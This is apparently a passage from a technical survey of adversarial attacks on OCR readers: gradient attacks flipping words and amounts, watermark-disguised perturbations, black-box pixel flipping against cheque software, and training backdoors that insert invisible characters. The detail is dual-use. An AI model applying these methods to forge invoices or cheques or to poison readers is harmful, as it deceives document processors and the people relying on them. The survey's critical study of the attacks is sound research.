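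They rendered the words in four typefaces, each in four styles. The table gives the percentage of the 120 words that Tesseract read as exactly the intended antonym.

| Typeface | Regular | Bold | Italic | Bold italic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arial | 94.2 | 96.7 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Courier | 79.2 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Georgia | 91.7 | 94.2 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| Times New Roman | 88.3 | 91.7 | 90.0 | 96.7 |

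The attack succeeded on 1,779 of 1,920 word images, or 92.7%. Tesseract had read at least 96.7% of the clean words correctly in every font, and it rejected no more than one altered word per font as too noisy. The average L2 distance ranged from 2.7 to 3.4. Turning one white pixel black gives a distance of 2 on Tesseract's scale, so a distance of 3.1 is equivalent to reversing about two and a half pixels, with the change spread over the word as faint grey marks.

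Regular Courier was the hardest font to attack, but this does not show that its letters are safer. Song and Shmatikov used the same $c$ and the same number of steps for every word. Searching for a suitable $c$ for each image, as Carlini and Wagner do, might have made some of the failed attacks succeed.

The document examples come from Hillary Clinton's published emails, which Song and Shmatikov rendered as clean images. In one, an acquaintance invites her to a dinner on "Tuesday, May 19" and asks for 5 minutes of her time. Tesseract read the date in the altered image as "Thursday, May 21", the 5 minutes as 50, and the signature "Terry" as "Jerry". The new date is plausible because the weekday is correct for May 21 and the email mentions a visit from May 19 to 21.

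In another email, a statement on Afghanistan, they changed "increase" to "decrease" in two places and left a third unchanged. In the recognised text, the United States was reducing its forces while its allies sent more. Words from the antonym list appear in 2,207 of the 7,945 emails, so an attacker would often find a word to reverse. But they demonstrated this on only two documents and gave no success rate for complete emails.

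### When a program reads the result

If the recognised text goes directly to another program, the attacker's words don't need to make sense. Song and Shmatikov tested classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. For every word in a review, their algorithm tries all vocabulary words within an edit distance of 2 and keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's score for the correct label. It then makes the most damaging replacements first and stops when the score is low enough.

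Pushing the score below 0.1 required replacing about 30% of the words in short Rotten Tomatoes reviews. In longer IMDB reviews, replacing 1% to 2% of the words brought it below 0.01. The two tests used different classifiers, so review length may not be the only reason for the difference.

They rendered 250 reviews from each collection as images and attacked them so that Tesseract would output the altered text. The classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 5% on Rotten Tomatoes and to 0% on IMDB. In one review, Tesseract read "fun" as "junk" and "best" as "mess", and the positive score dropped from 0.91 to 0.07.

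Song and Shmatikov chose reviews that the classifier had judged correctly and for which the word replacements had already worked, so these figures show how reliably the image attack delivers a harmful text, not how it performs on a random sample of reviews. Tesseract also didn't have to reproduce every replacement. On IMDB, its output matched the intended text 88.7% of the time, yet every review was misclassified.

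They then attacked a program that sorts newsgroup messages into atheism, religion, graphics and space. Working on the text alone, they could get the program to reclassify at least 97.5% of messages from any of these topics as any other. Most of these changes required altering 5% to 14% of the words, but changing religion to space took 34%. When they rendered 250 successful cases as images, the program assigned 86.3% to the chosen topic. This is a harder test than the reviews, because the program must assign each message to one particular class, not just any wrong one.

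The attack can also contaminate training data. A company might build a sentiment classifier from scanned reviews that people have already labelled. If Tesseract misreads a positive review as negative but the label stays positive, the classifier learns the wrong associations. Song and Shmatikov replaced part of the Rotten Tomatoes training set with such texts, and the retrained classifier became less accurate.

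They tested the image stage separately on 300 of these texts, and Tesseract produced the intended text 91.3% of the time. On average, the attack had to change 87% of the words. The average distortion was only 2.06 per changed word, but with so many words marked, the page would look much dirtier than one with a single altered amount. An attacker would also need access to the scans before the company processed them.

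### Finding the balance faster

Trying several values of $c$ slows an attack because each value needs its own run. In *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2018) instead adjusted the balance automatically as the optimisation altered the image. They attacked CRNN on cropped words from photographs.

Their baseline minimises $C+\lambda D$, where $C$ is the CTC loss and $D$ the distortion. The constant now multiplies the distortion, so a large $\lambda$ favours faint changes, whereas a large $c$ in Song and Shmatikov's attack favours success. The adaptive attack replaces $\lambda$ with two variables, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and minimises

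$$\frac{D}{\lambda_1^2}+\frac{C}{\lambda_2^2}+\ln\lambda_1^2+T\ln\lambda_2^2+\frac{1}{\lambda_2^2}$$

over the image and both variables together. Here $D$ is the squared L2 distance and $T$ the number of frames. The logarithms stop the optimisation from making $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ enormous, which would otherwise reduce the first two terms to nothing.

Yuan and colleagues adapted the formula from a method for training one network on several tasks, each with its own level of uncertainty. They modelled the original image as a noisy version of the altered one, with noise level $\lambda_1$, and used $\lambda_2$ to flatten or sharpen the recogniser's probabilities. The CTC loss sums over many alignments, so they simplified it with a bound that includes only two of them. The derivation is approximate, and the method is justified mainly by how well it works.

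Setting the derivatives to zero shows what the formula does. For a given image, the best values are

$$\lambda_1^2=D,\qquad \lambda_2^2=\frac{C+1}{T}$$

so the CTC loss has a weight of $T/(C+1)$. With 25 frames, this weight is 2.5 when the loss is 9 and 20 when the loss has fallen to 0.25. The pressure to keep the target string therefore increases as the attack approaches success, while the rest of the optimisation tries to shrink the distortion. The weight of the distortion is $1/D$, which would be infinite for an unaltered image, so the attack has to approach these values gradually and cannot apply them from the start.

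The table compares the methods on word images from a 2013 competition. The target was a common word of the same length as the original, and the binary searches started from $\lambda=0.1$.

| Choice of balance | Success | Average L2 distance | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, λ = 0.1 | 99.9% | 3.57 | 1,622 |
| Fixed, λ = 1 | 88.6% | 1.75 | 527 |
| Fixed, λ = 10 | 53.4% | 0.44 | 180 |
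| Binary search, 3 steps | 100% | 1.64 | 1,532 |
| Binary search, 10 steps | 100% | 1.58 | 2,139 |
| Adaptive | 100% | 2.15 | 480 |

The adaptive attack needed about a third of the iterations of a three-step search, but its changes were 31% larger. On IIIT5K, it was six times as fast and its changes were 33% larger. On a collection of words from street photographs, it was 2.7 times as fast and its changes were only 8% larger. Yuan and colleagues summarise the speed-up as three to six times. Speed matters more to someone who needs thousands of altered images, for instance to train a more robust recogniser, than to a forger who is working on one invoice and can wait for a fainter result.

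One of their examples turns "IMPORTED" into "BUSINESS", which has a different letter in every position. An attacker with access to CRNN's parameters can therefore make it output words that don't look like the original, at least when the input is a single cropped word.

To see where the changes fall, Yuan and colleagues trained the same kind of reader on strings of MNIST digits. They then inserted, repeated, replaced or deleted one digit, and examined 100 images for each operation. For example, "24500" became "294500", "245500", "29500" or "2400".

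The CTC alignment changed only around the altered digit, usually within the first 100 iterations. Early changes to the image appeared on the edges of nearby digits and resembled the target. The remaining iterations reduced them to an abstract pattern that people could not recognise. So the recogniser uses context from the whole string, but an attacker can still confine most of the damage to one place, as turning "pay 100" into "pay 700" requires.

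The CTC loss itself may also waste distortion, because it keeps rewarding a more probable target after the decoder has started to return it. Carlini and Wagner had already found that the choice of loss can change the distortion of an attack on images by a factor of three. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), which attacks speech recognition, they first find a successful recording with the CTC loss and fix the alignment it produces. They then minimise

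$$\|\delta\|_2^2+\sum_i c_i\,\ell_i(x+\delta,\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the fixed alignment and each frame $i$ has its own loss $\ell_i$ and weight $c_i$. The attacker can spend more distortion on a stubborn frame and less on frames that already give the right symbol. They designed this version for greedy decoding, so an attacker would have to check that Tesseract's beam search returns the same text.

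### Attacking CTC and attention with one method

Xu and colleagues extended gradient attacks to attention decoders in 2020. For both types of recogniser, they minimise

$$L(x',l')+\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2$$

where $l'$ is the attacker's string and $L$ depends on how the reader produces its output.

For a CTC reader, $L$ is the CTC loss for $l'$. Xu and colleagues split each path after frame $k$, the last one that belongs to a changed character:

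$$p(\pi'\mid x')=\prod_{t\le k}y_t(\pi'_t)\ \prod_{t>k}y_t(\pi'_t)$$

They treat the second product as constant because the characters after frame $k$ stay the same, which leaves only the first product to maximise. This is an approximation, since the bidirectional LSTMs let a change early in the word affect later frames. But if the recogniser already gives the later characters probabilities close to 1, those probabilities contribute little to the gradient.

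For an attention decoder, the loss is a sum over characters. If $K$ is the set of changed positions, the same reasoning gives

$$L_{\text{att}}(x',l')\approx\text{constant}-\sum_{j\in K}\ln p(l'_j\mid x',\,l'_1,\dots,l'_{j-1})$$

Their final objective takes the largest of these terms, so each step works on the changed character that is furthest from being accepted. The approximation is rougher here because changing one letter can affect the prediction of the next. To turn "horse" into "house", the attacker changes only the third letter, but the decoder then predicts the "s" after "hou" instead of "hor", so the probability of "s" may change. In a targeted attack, the optimisation continues until the decoder returns the complete target string, so an error in the approximation adds steps but does not produce a false success.

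An untargeted attack takes its steps in the opposite direction, to make the true text less probable. In both cases, Xu and colleagues divide the gradient by its own L2 norm before each step:

$$\delta\leftarrow\text{clip}\Big(\delta+\mu\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\Big)$$

Every step therefore has length $\mu$, however weak the gradient. The value of $\mu$ starts at 0.1 and is reduced to 0.01. Sixteen steps of 0.1 can move the image by at most 1.6, which is consistent with the average distance of 1.25 after 16 iterations on CRNN. Clipping keeps the change below 0.2.

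They tested five readers on seven collections of photographed words and two of computer-generated ones. The table gives the results on IIIT5K. The targeted attack aimed for a string with two characters substituted (an edit distance of 2), while the untargeted attack succeeded if the output changed at all.

| Reader | Output | Targeted success | Targeted iterations | Untargeted success | Untargeted iterations |
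|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | CTC | 99.9% | 16 | 98.3% | 9 |
| Rosetta | CTC | 99.6% | 29 | 99.9% | 2 |
| STAR-Net | CTC | 99.9% | 24 | 99.5% | 6 |
| RARE | attention | 99.8% | 17 | 100.0% | 3 |
| TRBA | attention | 99.4% | 45 | 100.0% | 5 |

The targeted success rate was at least 99.1% on all nine collections. TRBA, the most accurate recogniser, usually took the most iterations to attack, but its accuracy gave it no real protection.

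The untargeted success rates need more careful interpretation, because an edit distance of 1 counts as success. One example is "open" read as "openn", which a spelling check would probably correct. The lowest untargeted rate, 92.3%, is for CRNN on one of the computer-generated collections, where the targeted attack succeeded every time. Any image that produces the attacker's string also produces a wrong string, so an untargeted attack cannot be harder than a targeted one. The failures must therefore come from the optimisation, not from any resistance in CRNN.

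Xu and colleagues report that their attack takes 20 to 50 iterations, compared with hundreds or thousands for Yuan and colleagues' attack. Part of this reduction may come from easier targets, since Xu's attack usually changed two letters while Yuan's replaced whole words. In a test on another collection, raising the edit distance from 1 to 2 increased the iterations from 14 to 26 for CRNN and from 42 to 72 for TRBA.

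In these experiments, a white-box attacker, who has the model's parameters, could make Tesseract and the five scene-text readers return a chosen wrong word nearly every time, whether the output stage used CTC or attention. However, the attacks on scene text altered words that were already cropped and fed them to the recogniser. A photograph of a street would first pass through a program that finds and crops the words, and that step could shift or rescale the perturbation.

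### Readers the attacker did not optimise for

Few outside attackers have the parameters of the reader they want to fool, so Xu and colleagues tested each reader on the images they had made to attack the others. This table gives the average success rates over the seven photographic collections. Each row is for the reader whose gradients were used to make the images, and each column is for the reader tested on them.

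| Made on | CRNN | Rosetta | STAR-Net | RARE | TRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | – | 25.1% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 16.0% |
| Rosetta | 11.9% | – | 9.1% | 13.5% | 6.2% |
| STAR-Net | 15.2% | 16.3% | – | 19.4% | 9.8% |
| RARE | 16.3% | 14.4% | 10.4% | – | 9.1% |
| TRBA | 13.6% | 14.4% | 9.5% | 15.8% | – |

Adversarial images made against CRNN, the simplest of the five readers, transferred best to the others. Their highest success rate on another reader was 33%, compared with nearly 100% on CRNN itself. The experiment had no control with random noise of the same size, so some of these errors might have occurred without optimisation.

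The attack was also badly suited to transfer. It stops as soon as the first reader misreads the image, so the image is often only just over that reader's decision boundary, and another reader's boundary may lie elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner recommend aiming for a clear margin when an image has to fool a second model. The low transfer rates were therefore measured on images that barely fooled the first reader, and larger changes might have transferred better.

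Adversarial images transfer more easily between these five readers than between complete OCR programs. All five receive a cropped word in the same format, and Xu and colleagues used versions trained on the same synthetic data. Song and Shmatikov's images failed on OCRopus, legacy Tesseract and the open-source program GOCR, all of which prepare the line differently before recognising it.

Xu and colleagues also tested their attacks on a commercial service, Baidu OCR, using 800 images from the photographic collections. Adversarial images made on CRNN succeeded 26.7% of the time with the targeted attack and 22.3% with the untargeted one. For images made on TRBA, the rates were 25.1% and 20.9%.

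These figures are weak evidence that the attack fooled Baidu, because Xu and colleagues do not report Baidu's error rate on the same 800 images before the attack. Their own five readers misread between 6% and 36% of the clean words in most of these collections, so ordinary errors could account for much of the result.

The targeted rate probably doesn't measure how often Baidu returned the attacker's string either. If it did, it could not exceed the untargeted rate for the same images, and the examples include "graphic" read as "9raphic", an unlikely target. The targeted images probably caused more misreadings because their changes were larger.

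Some untargeted changes were so small that rounding could have removed part of them when the image was saved. On IIIT5K, the changes for Rosetta had an average L2 norm of 0.32. Spread evenly over a word image of 32 by 100 pixels, that is about 0.7 of one grey level per pixel in an ordinary image file. CRNN's changes were nearly three times as large, but they also had to survive rounding and whatever processing Baidu applied.

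Because attacks transfer poorly from one reader to another, later attackers have turned to querying the target reader itself. In *AIRRI* (2026), a black-box attack made three current engines misread more than 70% of the words in the attacked area. However, it could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full range, far more than the faint changes made by the gradient attacks. Sun and colleagues have not yet achieved a controlled, targeted rewrite using only the output text.

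### One word on paper

An altered image that works as a file may fail after printing, because the printer and scanner blur it, rescale it and change its grey levels. To prepare for this, Song and Shmatikov optimised the image at several sizes at once, roughly

$$\min_{x'}\ c\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_{\text{CTC}}\big(f(S_i(x')),t'\big)+\|x'-x\|_2^2$$

where each $S_i$ rescales the image by a different factor. They also continued until the CTC loss was very small, so that the recogniser would be confident in the wrong word and some of that confidence could be lost in scanning.

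They printed an altered image of the word "superiority" on A4 paper and scanned it at 72 dots per inch. Tesseract read it as "inferiority". The L2 distance was 14.3, about five times that of their digital examples, and the marks around the letters were much easier to see. This is the only printed example they show, and they give no success rate for printed words.

The main obstacle is that Tesseract can reject noisy images, returning no text. Song and Shmatikov tested 500 word images and found that the rejection rate increased with the size of the perturbation. A perturbation must be strong to survive scanning, but a strong one is more likely to be rejected. L2 distance does not fully predict rejection, since Tesseract rejected one altered image of "implicitly" at a distance of 2.34, less than the average for their successful attacks.

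Song and Shmatikov point out that an attacker's changes are easier to hide in speech, because designers expect background noise and train speech recognisers to transcribe through it. A clean printed page has no such noise to hide the changes. Later attackers disguised the visible marks as watermarks.

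## Watermarks, black-and-white images and backdoors, 2020 to 2023

The first gradient attacks on text readers had three weaknesses. Their grey specks showed on white paper, binarisation erased faint changes, and the attacks needed the model's parameters, which few outsiders had. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers worked on these problems separately, disguising the specks as watermarks, searching for single pixels to flip between black and white, and tampering with a text reader's training.

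### Perturbations inside a watermark

People are used to pale words such as "confidential" behind the text of a document and read past them. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, took advantage of this habit by fixing the outline of a watermark in advance and altering only the pixels inside it. Let $\Omega$ be a mask with a 1 for each pixel inside the watermark and a 0 for each pixel outside. The attacker solves

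$$\min_{x'}\ L_{\text{CTC}}(f(x'),t')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le 0.2,\quad (1-\Omega)\odot(x'-x)=0$$

The last condition forces the change to zero everywhere outside the watermark. The limit of 0.2 allows a white pixel to become light grey or a black one to become dark grey.

The method resembles PGD, but it multiplies each step by the mask and also keeps a running direction $g$:

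$$g^{(k+1)}=\mu g^{(k)}+\frac{\nabla_x L_{\text{CTC}}}{\|\nabla_x L_{\text{CTC}}\|},\qquad x^{(k+1)}=x^{(k)}-\alpha\,\Omega\odot\mathrm{sign}\big(g^{(k+1)}\big)$$

The constant $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier direction carries over. This momentum steadies the steps when successive gradients disagree and helps the attack escape points where plain gradient steps would get stuck. The paper has a plus sign before $\alpha$, which would make the attacker's string less probable, so the program presumably used a minus.

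Chen and Xu attacked a Chinese text recogniser that had a convolutional network and a CTC output. It covered 5,989 characters and read 98.3% of its validation images correctly. They chose pairs of characters that look alike but have opposite meanings, and found 158 newspaper sentences in which swapping one for the other left the syntax intact. In one example, an instruction to drive on the left becomes one to drive on the right.

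They compared an unconfined attack with four masked versions. Structural similarity in the table is 100 for identical images. The paper also gives mean squared errors and signal-to-noise ratios, which rank the versions differently. The JPEG column shows how often the intended text survived heavy compression.

| Where the change falls | Intended text | Any error | Structural similarity | Intended text after JPEG | Any error on Tesseract |
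|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the line | 92.4% | 93.7% | 84.9 | 38.6% | 84.2% |
| Inside the watermark | 60.8% | 61.4% | 96.0 | 46.2% | 88.0% |
| Inside the watermark, darkening only | 52.5% | 53.2% | 94.1 | 47.5% | 88.6% |
| Inside a watermark already filled with grey | 55.1% | 71.5% | 89.0 | 22.8% | 100% |
| Around the edges of the strokes | 87.3% | 88.0% | 93.9 | 56.3% | 83.5% |
| Plain watermark, nothing computed | – | 37.9% | 93.4 | – | 17.1% |

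Confining the change to the watermark reduced the number of successful attacks by about a third. Chen and Xu attribute this to always putting the watermark in the middle of the line, wherever the target character was. The version that confines the change to the area around the strokes avoids this problem and worked almost as often as the unconfined attack. Its output looks like slightly bold or badly printed text.

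The computed perturbation alone was often too sparse to look like a watermark. Filling the watermark's shape with grey first made it more convincing, but the plain grey watermark alone caused errors in 37.9% of sentences, so the perturbation does not account for all of the 71.5% error rate when the two were combined.

Under compression, the unconfined attack lost more than half of its successes and fell behind three of the masked versions. After a light Gaussian blur, all but the grey-filled version had success rates between 46% and 53%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, reduced how often the reader produced the intended text to 2.5% or less, but it blurred the characters so badly that the reader got at least 95% of the sentences wrong. Chen and Xu also tried inpainting, which erases a watermark and fills the hole from the surrounding pixels,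 but it removed so much of the text that people could no longer read it. They don't report results for clean sentences under the same treatments, so it is hard to separate the damage done by the attack from that done by the filter.

The altered images also caused errors in Tesseract, which the attack had not used. Tesseract made errors in 17.1% of sentences with a plain watermark and in at least 83.5% with the altered images. Chen and Xu suggest that the perturbations may damage features that different readers rely on, or that Tesseract may cope badly with noise. A control with random noise of the same strength would have helped to decide between these explanations. Tesseract returned the intended text for 30 or 31 of the 158 sentences in four of the versions, and for none in the grey-filled one.

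Two demonstrations use more realistic documents. On a driving licence, the reader read the number NHL12506717 as NAL12505717. In a paragraph from a Chinese company's annual report, it read liquor revenue of 31,594.15 (in units of 10,000 yuan) as 81,594.15. Chen and Xu say they altered all the revenue numbers, but the printed output still gives the correct revenue from property and soft drinks. The altered liquor revenue also exceeds the company's total revenue of about 70,600, so a program that checks whether the parts add up would reject it.

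### Putting the watermark over the right letter

Two of these problems, the fixed position and the murky text, led to a second version of the attack. In *FAWA*, Chen, Sun and Xu first attack the line without restricting which pixels can change. They group the changed pixels into regions and select the largest, which normally lies over the target letter. They then use a watermark large enough to cover that region as the mask and restart the attack inside it.

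They compute the perturbation in two ways. One uses momentum, as before, but divides the accumulated gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking its sign, so more influential pixels change more. In a comparison without watermarks, taking the sign needed only 10 or 11 iterations but caused about six times the distortion. The other way is Song and Shmatikov's optimisation with the mask applied to the variable inside the tanh.

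To keep the text legible, they leave the letters themselves free of the initial grey. They can also colour the watermark. Many readers convert colour to grey with the formula

$$\text{grey}=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$$

so an attacker can fix red at its maximum and blue at zero, then choose the green value that gives the required grey. The initial grey of 0.682 becomes an orange with a green value of about 166 out of 255. The reader receives the same grey values as before, apart from rounding, while people see black text on orange, which is easier to read than black on grey.

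The attacks targeted Calamari, an open-source reader with convolutional layers, an LSTM and a CTC output. The test images showed 1,092 words, 1,479 sentences and 97 paragraphs from film reviews, rendered in five typefaces. Calamari read all the clean images correctly. For letter-level attacks, the target output was a valid word at an edit distance of 1 from the original, such as "pants" for "parts". For word-level attacks, it was a random dictionary word of the same length.

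All the main attacks reached a 100% success rate, with or without a watermark, so Chen and colleagues compared distortion and speed. The table gives the mean squared error for pixel values from 0 to 255, with the average number of iterations in brackets. The letter rows are for the easiest replacements.

| Attack | Typeface | Unconfined | In a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter, gradient steps | Courier | 10.5 (59) | 2.8 (30) |
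| One letter, gradient steps | Arial | 29.8 (51) | 9.4 (13) |
| One letter, optimisation | Courier | 25.4 (266) | 16.7 (116) |
| One letter, optimisation | Arial | 56.3 (304) | 37.2 (30) |
| Whole word, gradient steps | Courier | 50.6 (235) | 12.9 (51) |
| Whole word, gradient steps | Arial | 133.9 (222) | 44.6 (138) |

On average, they report 60% less perturbation and 78% fewer iterations. However, the distortion figures must measure only the computed change on top of the watermark, not the watermark itself. The watermark's grey is 81 levels darker than white paper, so every watermark pixel on the background contributes a squared difference of about 6,600. A watermark over a tenth of the image would add roughly 660 to the mean squared error, many times the largest value in the table. The finished image would therefore differ from the original page much more than in the unconfined attack,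 but the difference would look ordinary.

The grey of the watermark also makes the attack easier by reducing the text's contrast. On a uniformly grey background with no watermark shape, the attack needed 72% less perturbation than on white. Plain watermarks with no adversarial perturbation reduced Calamari's accuracy from 100% to 71.5% on Arial and 6.6% on Courier, whose thin strokes often disappeared from the output. An attacker can therefore cause some errors without computing gradients, which matter when the attacker wants a specific wrong word.

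When Chen and colleagues moved the watermark about ten pixels to the right, so that it no longer covered the target letter, the attack needed on average 18 times as much distortion and 34 times as many iterations. It still succeeded on 83% of Courier words and on 36% to 45% in the other typefaces. Because the LSTM uses context, an attacker can change how a letter is recognised without altering the letter itself.

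They also used the method to correct OCR errors. An office, for example, may want the word "urgent" to be visible across a page without causing OCR errors. With the true text as the target, one to five iterations restored Calamari's accuracy to 100% in all five typefaces.

Changes to longer texts are harder to disguise as watermarks. In one review, coloured watermarks turned praise into criticism, and Chen and colleagues added harmless watermarks between the harmful ones to make the pattern look regular. The altered review had a mean squared error of 9.4, compared with 735 for a Chinese paragraph with most of its facts altered. They attribute the larger error to the complex structure of Chinese characters.

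Neither watermark study asked people to read the images or say whether anything looked suspicious. The claim that the watermarks look natural rests on similarity scores and the researchers' own examples. Most of the experiments put "ecml" in heavy type across a word, and an unexplained mark like that might well attract attention on an invoice. Later work by others used watermarks to attack vision-language models.

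### Flipping pixels at the edge of a stroke

A different difficulty arises when the reader binarises its input, for example by turning every grey value below 128 black and the rest white. Chen and Xu's changes take a white pixel from 255 to no lower than 204, and a black one from 0 to no higher than 51. Neither change crosses the threshold, so if the original image is purely black and white, binarisation completely removes an attack that lacks the grey filling. In Chen and colleagues' version, the watermark starts at a grey of 174 and can fall to 123. Only pixels that use nearly the whole allowance turn black, and the rest of the watermark turns white. A threshold that adapts to the surrounding pixels could instead turn the whole watermark into solid black strokes across the text.

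Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, therefore worked directly on black-and-white images, where the attacker can only flip a pixel or leave it alone. The natural measure of the change is the L0 norm, the number of flipped pixels:

$$\min_{x'\in\{0,1\}^d}\ F(x')_y\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_0\le k$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixels, $F(x')_y$ is the reader's confidence in the true text $y$, and $k$ is the largest number of flips allowed. They set $k$ to a fifth of the average number of ink pixels per character. The attacker needs to see the confidence scores but nothing inside the model.

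Trying every combination is hopeless, since there are about $3.5\times10^{16}$ ways to choose seven pixels from a digit image with 784. The simplest version of the attack is greedy. It computes a gain for each pixel $p$,

$$\text{gain}(p)=F(x')_y-F(x'\text{ with pixel }p\text{ flipped})_y$$

and flips the pixel with the largest. It repeats this until the reader makes a mistake or the attack has used up its $k$ flips.

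This works, but a black pixel in the middle of white paper stands out, and each flip in a 784-pixel digit takes up to 784 queries. The full method, SCAR, makes the flips less noticeable by considering only pixels on the boundary between ink and paper, meaning those with at least one of their eight neighbours in the opposite colour. It usually needs slightly more flips, but they look like a rough edge.

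SCAR saves queries by trying promising pixels first. These are the neighbours of the last flipped pixel and any pixel that had a large gain in the previous round. If flipping one of them lowers the confidence by at least 0.1, SCAR keeps that flip without testing the others. Otherwise, it tests the whole boundary.

The simple greedy attack fooled a convolutional network that read 99% of MNIST digits correctly, succeeding on 80% of the images with seven pixel flips or fewer. The greedy attack and SCAR both eventually succeeded on nearly all the images, and SCAR needed nearly as few flips and far fewer queries. An attack that flips random pixels and keeps the flips that help levelled off at about 40% success. On handwritten amounts from Uruguayan bank cheques, its success rate was below 20%, because it scattered its flips over several digits without changing any of them enough.

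SCAR was tested on printed text by attacking Tesseract's neural engine with 100 four-letter words in Arial. An attack counted as successful only if Tesseract returned a different English word, so an empty or garbled output was a failure. SCAR changed about three-quarters of the words, including "race" to "rate" and "fate" to "ate", and flipping a single pixel was enough for about half of the 100. It also changed "yarn" to "yam", the same joining of "r" and "n" that causes errors in readers based on segmentation. The word "idle" took five flips, and most single flips increased Tesseract's confidence in the correct word, which explains why flipping pixels at random works so poorly.

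Such fragility is not inevitable. Balkanski and colleagues prove that no attack can promise to succeed with few flips on every classifier. Their proof uses templates of random +1 and −1 values. Any two of these differ in about half of the pixels, and each flip reduces the correct template's lead by at most 4, so an image that exactly matches its template withstands flips in almost a quarter of its pixels. For $m$ classes, the bound is

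$$\frac d4-\frac{\sqrt{2d\ln m}}{2}$$

which comes to 166 flips for a 784-pixel image and ten classes. This holds for only one especially safe image in each class. A second theorem covers random images and two classes, but it guarantees only $\sqrt d/8$ flips on average, or 3.5 at this size. The researchers also construct simple classifiers on which SCAR itself needs a number of flips proportional to the size of the image. Its success on real readers is therefore an experimental finding about those readers, with no guarantee for the next one.

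In *A Black-Box Attack on Optical Character Recognition Systems*, Bayram and Barner (2022) propose another search of this kind, the Efficient Combinatorial Black-box Adversarial Attack. Black-box attacks on black-and-white images already existed, but their search procedure is new, and they present it as simple and efficient. They argue that such images take less computation to attack than grey or coloured ones because each pixel has only two possible values. They tested the attack on two datasets and three classification networks. These tests provide narrower evidence than the title suggests, because assigning an image to one of a fixed set of classes is easier than reading a line of text.

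### Changing the amount on a cheque

Cheque software is harder to attack because it reads the amount twice, once in figures and once in words, with two separate models. It flags the cheque if the amounts disagree or if either reading has low confidence. An attacker who changes 401 to 701 must also make the second model read "four hundred one" as "seven hundred one".

The attacker cannot simply pick a wrong amount, because on a clean cheque both models assign nearly all their confidence to the true amount, and there may be no other amount that both list. Balkanski and colleagues first run an untargeted attack on both models, which lowers their confidence in the true amount and brings up other candidates. They take the lower of the two models' confidences in each candidate and choose the candidate for which this is highest. They then run a targeted attack on each part of the cheque.

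They licensed software from companies that supply most of the major US banks, and their attack succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%). In one case, both models read a cheque for $401 as $701 with at least 80% confidence. They report that both models were at least 50% confident in 76.5% of the successes, but no whole number out of 19 gives that percentage.

For these high-confidence cases, the attack flipped an average of 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words, on cheque images 1,000 pixels wide. It took 1,615 queries for the figures and 8,757 for the words, more than 10,000 in total. Each query to the licensed software cost a significant amount, and failed attempts added to the cost. Attacks that use only the reader's final answer also need many queries, often thousands in the experiments of *AIRRI*.

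A fraudster would realistically have to obtain a copy of the software, prepare the image privately and submit it once, rather than send the bank 10,000 versions of a cheque. The fraudster also has little control over the amount. One successful attack turned $2 into $3. Balkanski and colleagues suggest feeding the image file directly to the bank's app in place of the phone camera's picture, which they say is easy on Android. They did not print and photograph an altered cheque.

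### A reader that inserts invisible characters

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a model's training rather than the image, either by contributing poisoned examples to someone else's training set or by publishing a finished model for others to download. In *Invisible Threats*, Conti, Farronato and colleagues (2023) trained OCR models to recognise every letter correctly but add a zero-width character, which takes up no space on the screen, wherever a certain mark appeared.

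If the reader adds an invisible character after the "a" in "pay 100", a person still sees "pay 100", but the string now has eight characters instead of seven, and a simple search for "pay" will not find it. In earlier work by two of the researchers, inserting invisible characters made Google Translate turn "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you".

Conti and colleagues rendered 5,000 images of lines from Shakespeare in more than 100 typefaces. In the poisoned images, they placed a small greyscale or colour patch on the letter "a" or just to its right, and they added an invisible character after the "a" in the training text. Through CTC training, the reader learns to output the extra character when the patch is present. This character must be in the reader's alphabet, so a careful user could find it by listing the possible outputs.

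They trained 60 Calamari models, three for each combination of four kinds of patch and five poisoning rates (0%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training images). Patches beside the letter worked better than patches on top of it, probably because the surrounding ink did not obscure them. Italic typefaces were more vulnerable and bold ones more resistant.

Their success score needs some care. If $R$ is the percentage of patches that produce the invisible character and CER is the character error rate on the rest of the text, the score is

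$$\frac{R+(100-\text{CER})}{2}$$

A clean model that reads every other character correctly but never inserts the invisible character scores 50%. The paper reports a score above 80% with 40% of the images poisoned and 90% with more than 60% poisoned, though neither share is among the five in the experimental design. If the other characters are all correct, the backdoor responded to 60% of the patches at a score of 80%, and to 80% of them at a score of 90%. According to the abstract, the models output invisible characters for around 90% of the poisoned images, but this is true only if they also misread about 10% of the other characters.

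On images without patches, the character error rate stayed below 20% and rose slightly with the share of poisoned images. For clean printed text, 20% would be a very poor result, so it is hard to tell from this limit whether a user would notice anything wrong with the model.

The highest poisoning rate may produce a faulty reader rather than one with a backdoor. If every "a" in training carries a patch, the reader can learn to insert the invisible character after each "a", with or without a patch. The models trained at the 5% and 20% rates are more informative because most of their training images were clean, but the attack was weaker at those rates. Conti and colleagues did not run their readers' output through a translator or classifier, and rely on the earlier work to show the harm it would cause.

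### Access, visibility and preprocessing

| | Watermark | Flipped pixels | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Model parameters | Confidence scores and often thousands of queries | Training data, or supply of the model |
| Visible on the page | Pale or coloured lettering | Slightly rough strokes | A small patch by a letter |
| Visible in the output | Wrong word or number | Wrong word or number | Nothing |
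| After binarisation | Mostly lost at a mid-grey threshold | Survives by design | Not reported |
| After blur or JPEG | About half of the targeted attacks survive in the better versions | Not reported | Not reported |

Sun and colleagues list a standard technique, expectation over transformation, that optimises a perturbation over a range of likely distortions. Neither watermark attack used it, and both might have survived more processing if they had.

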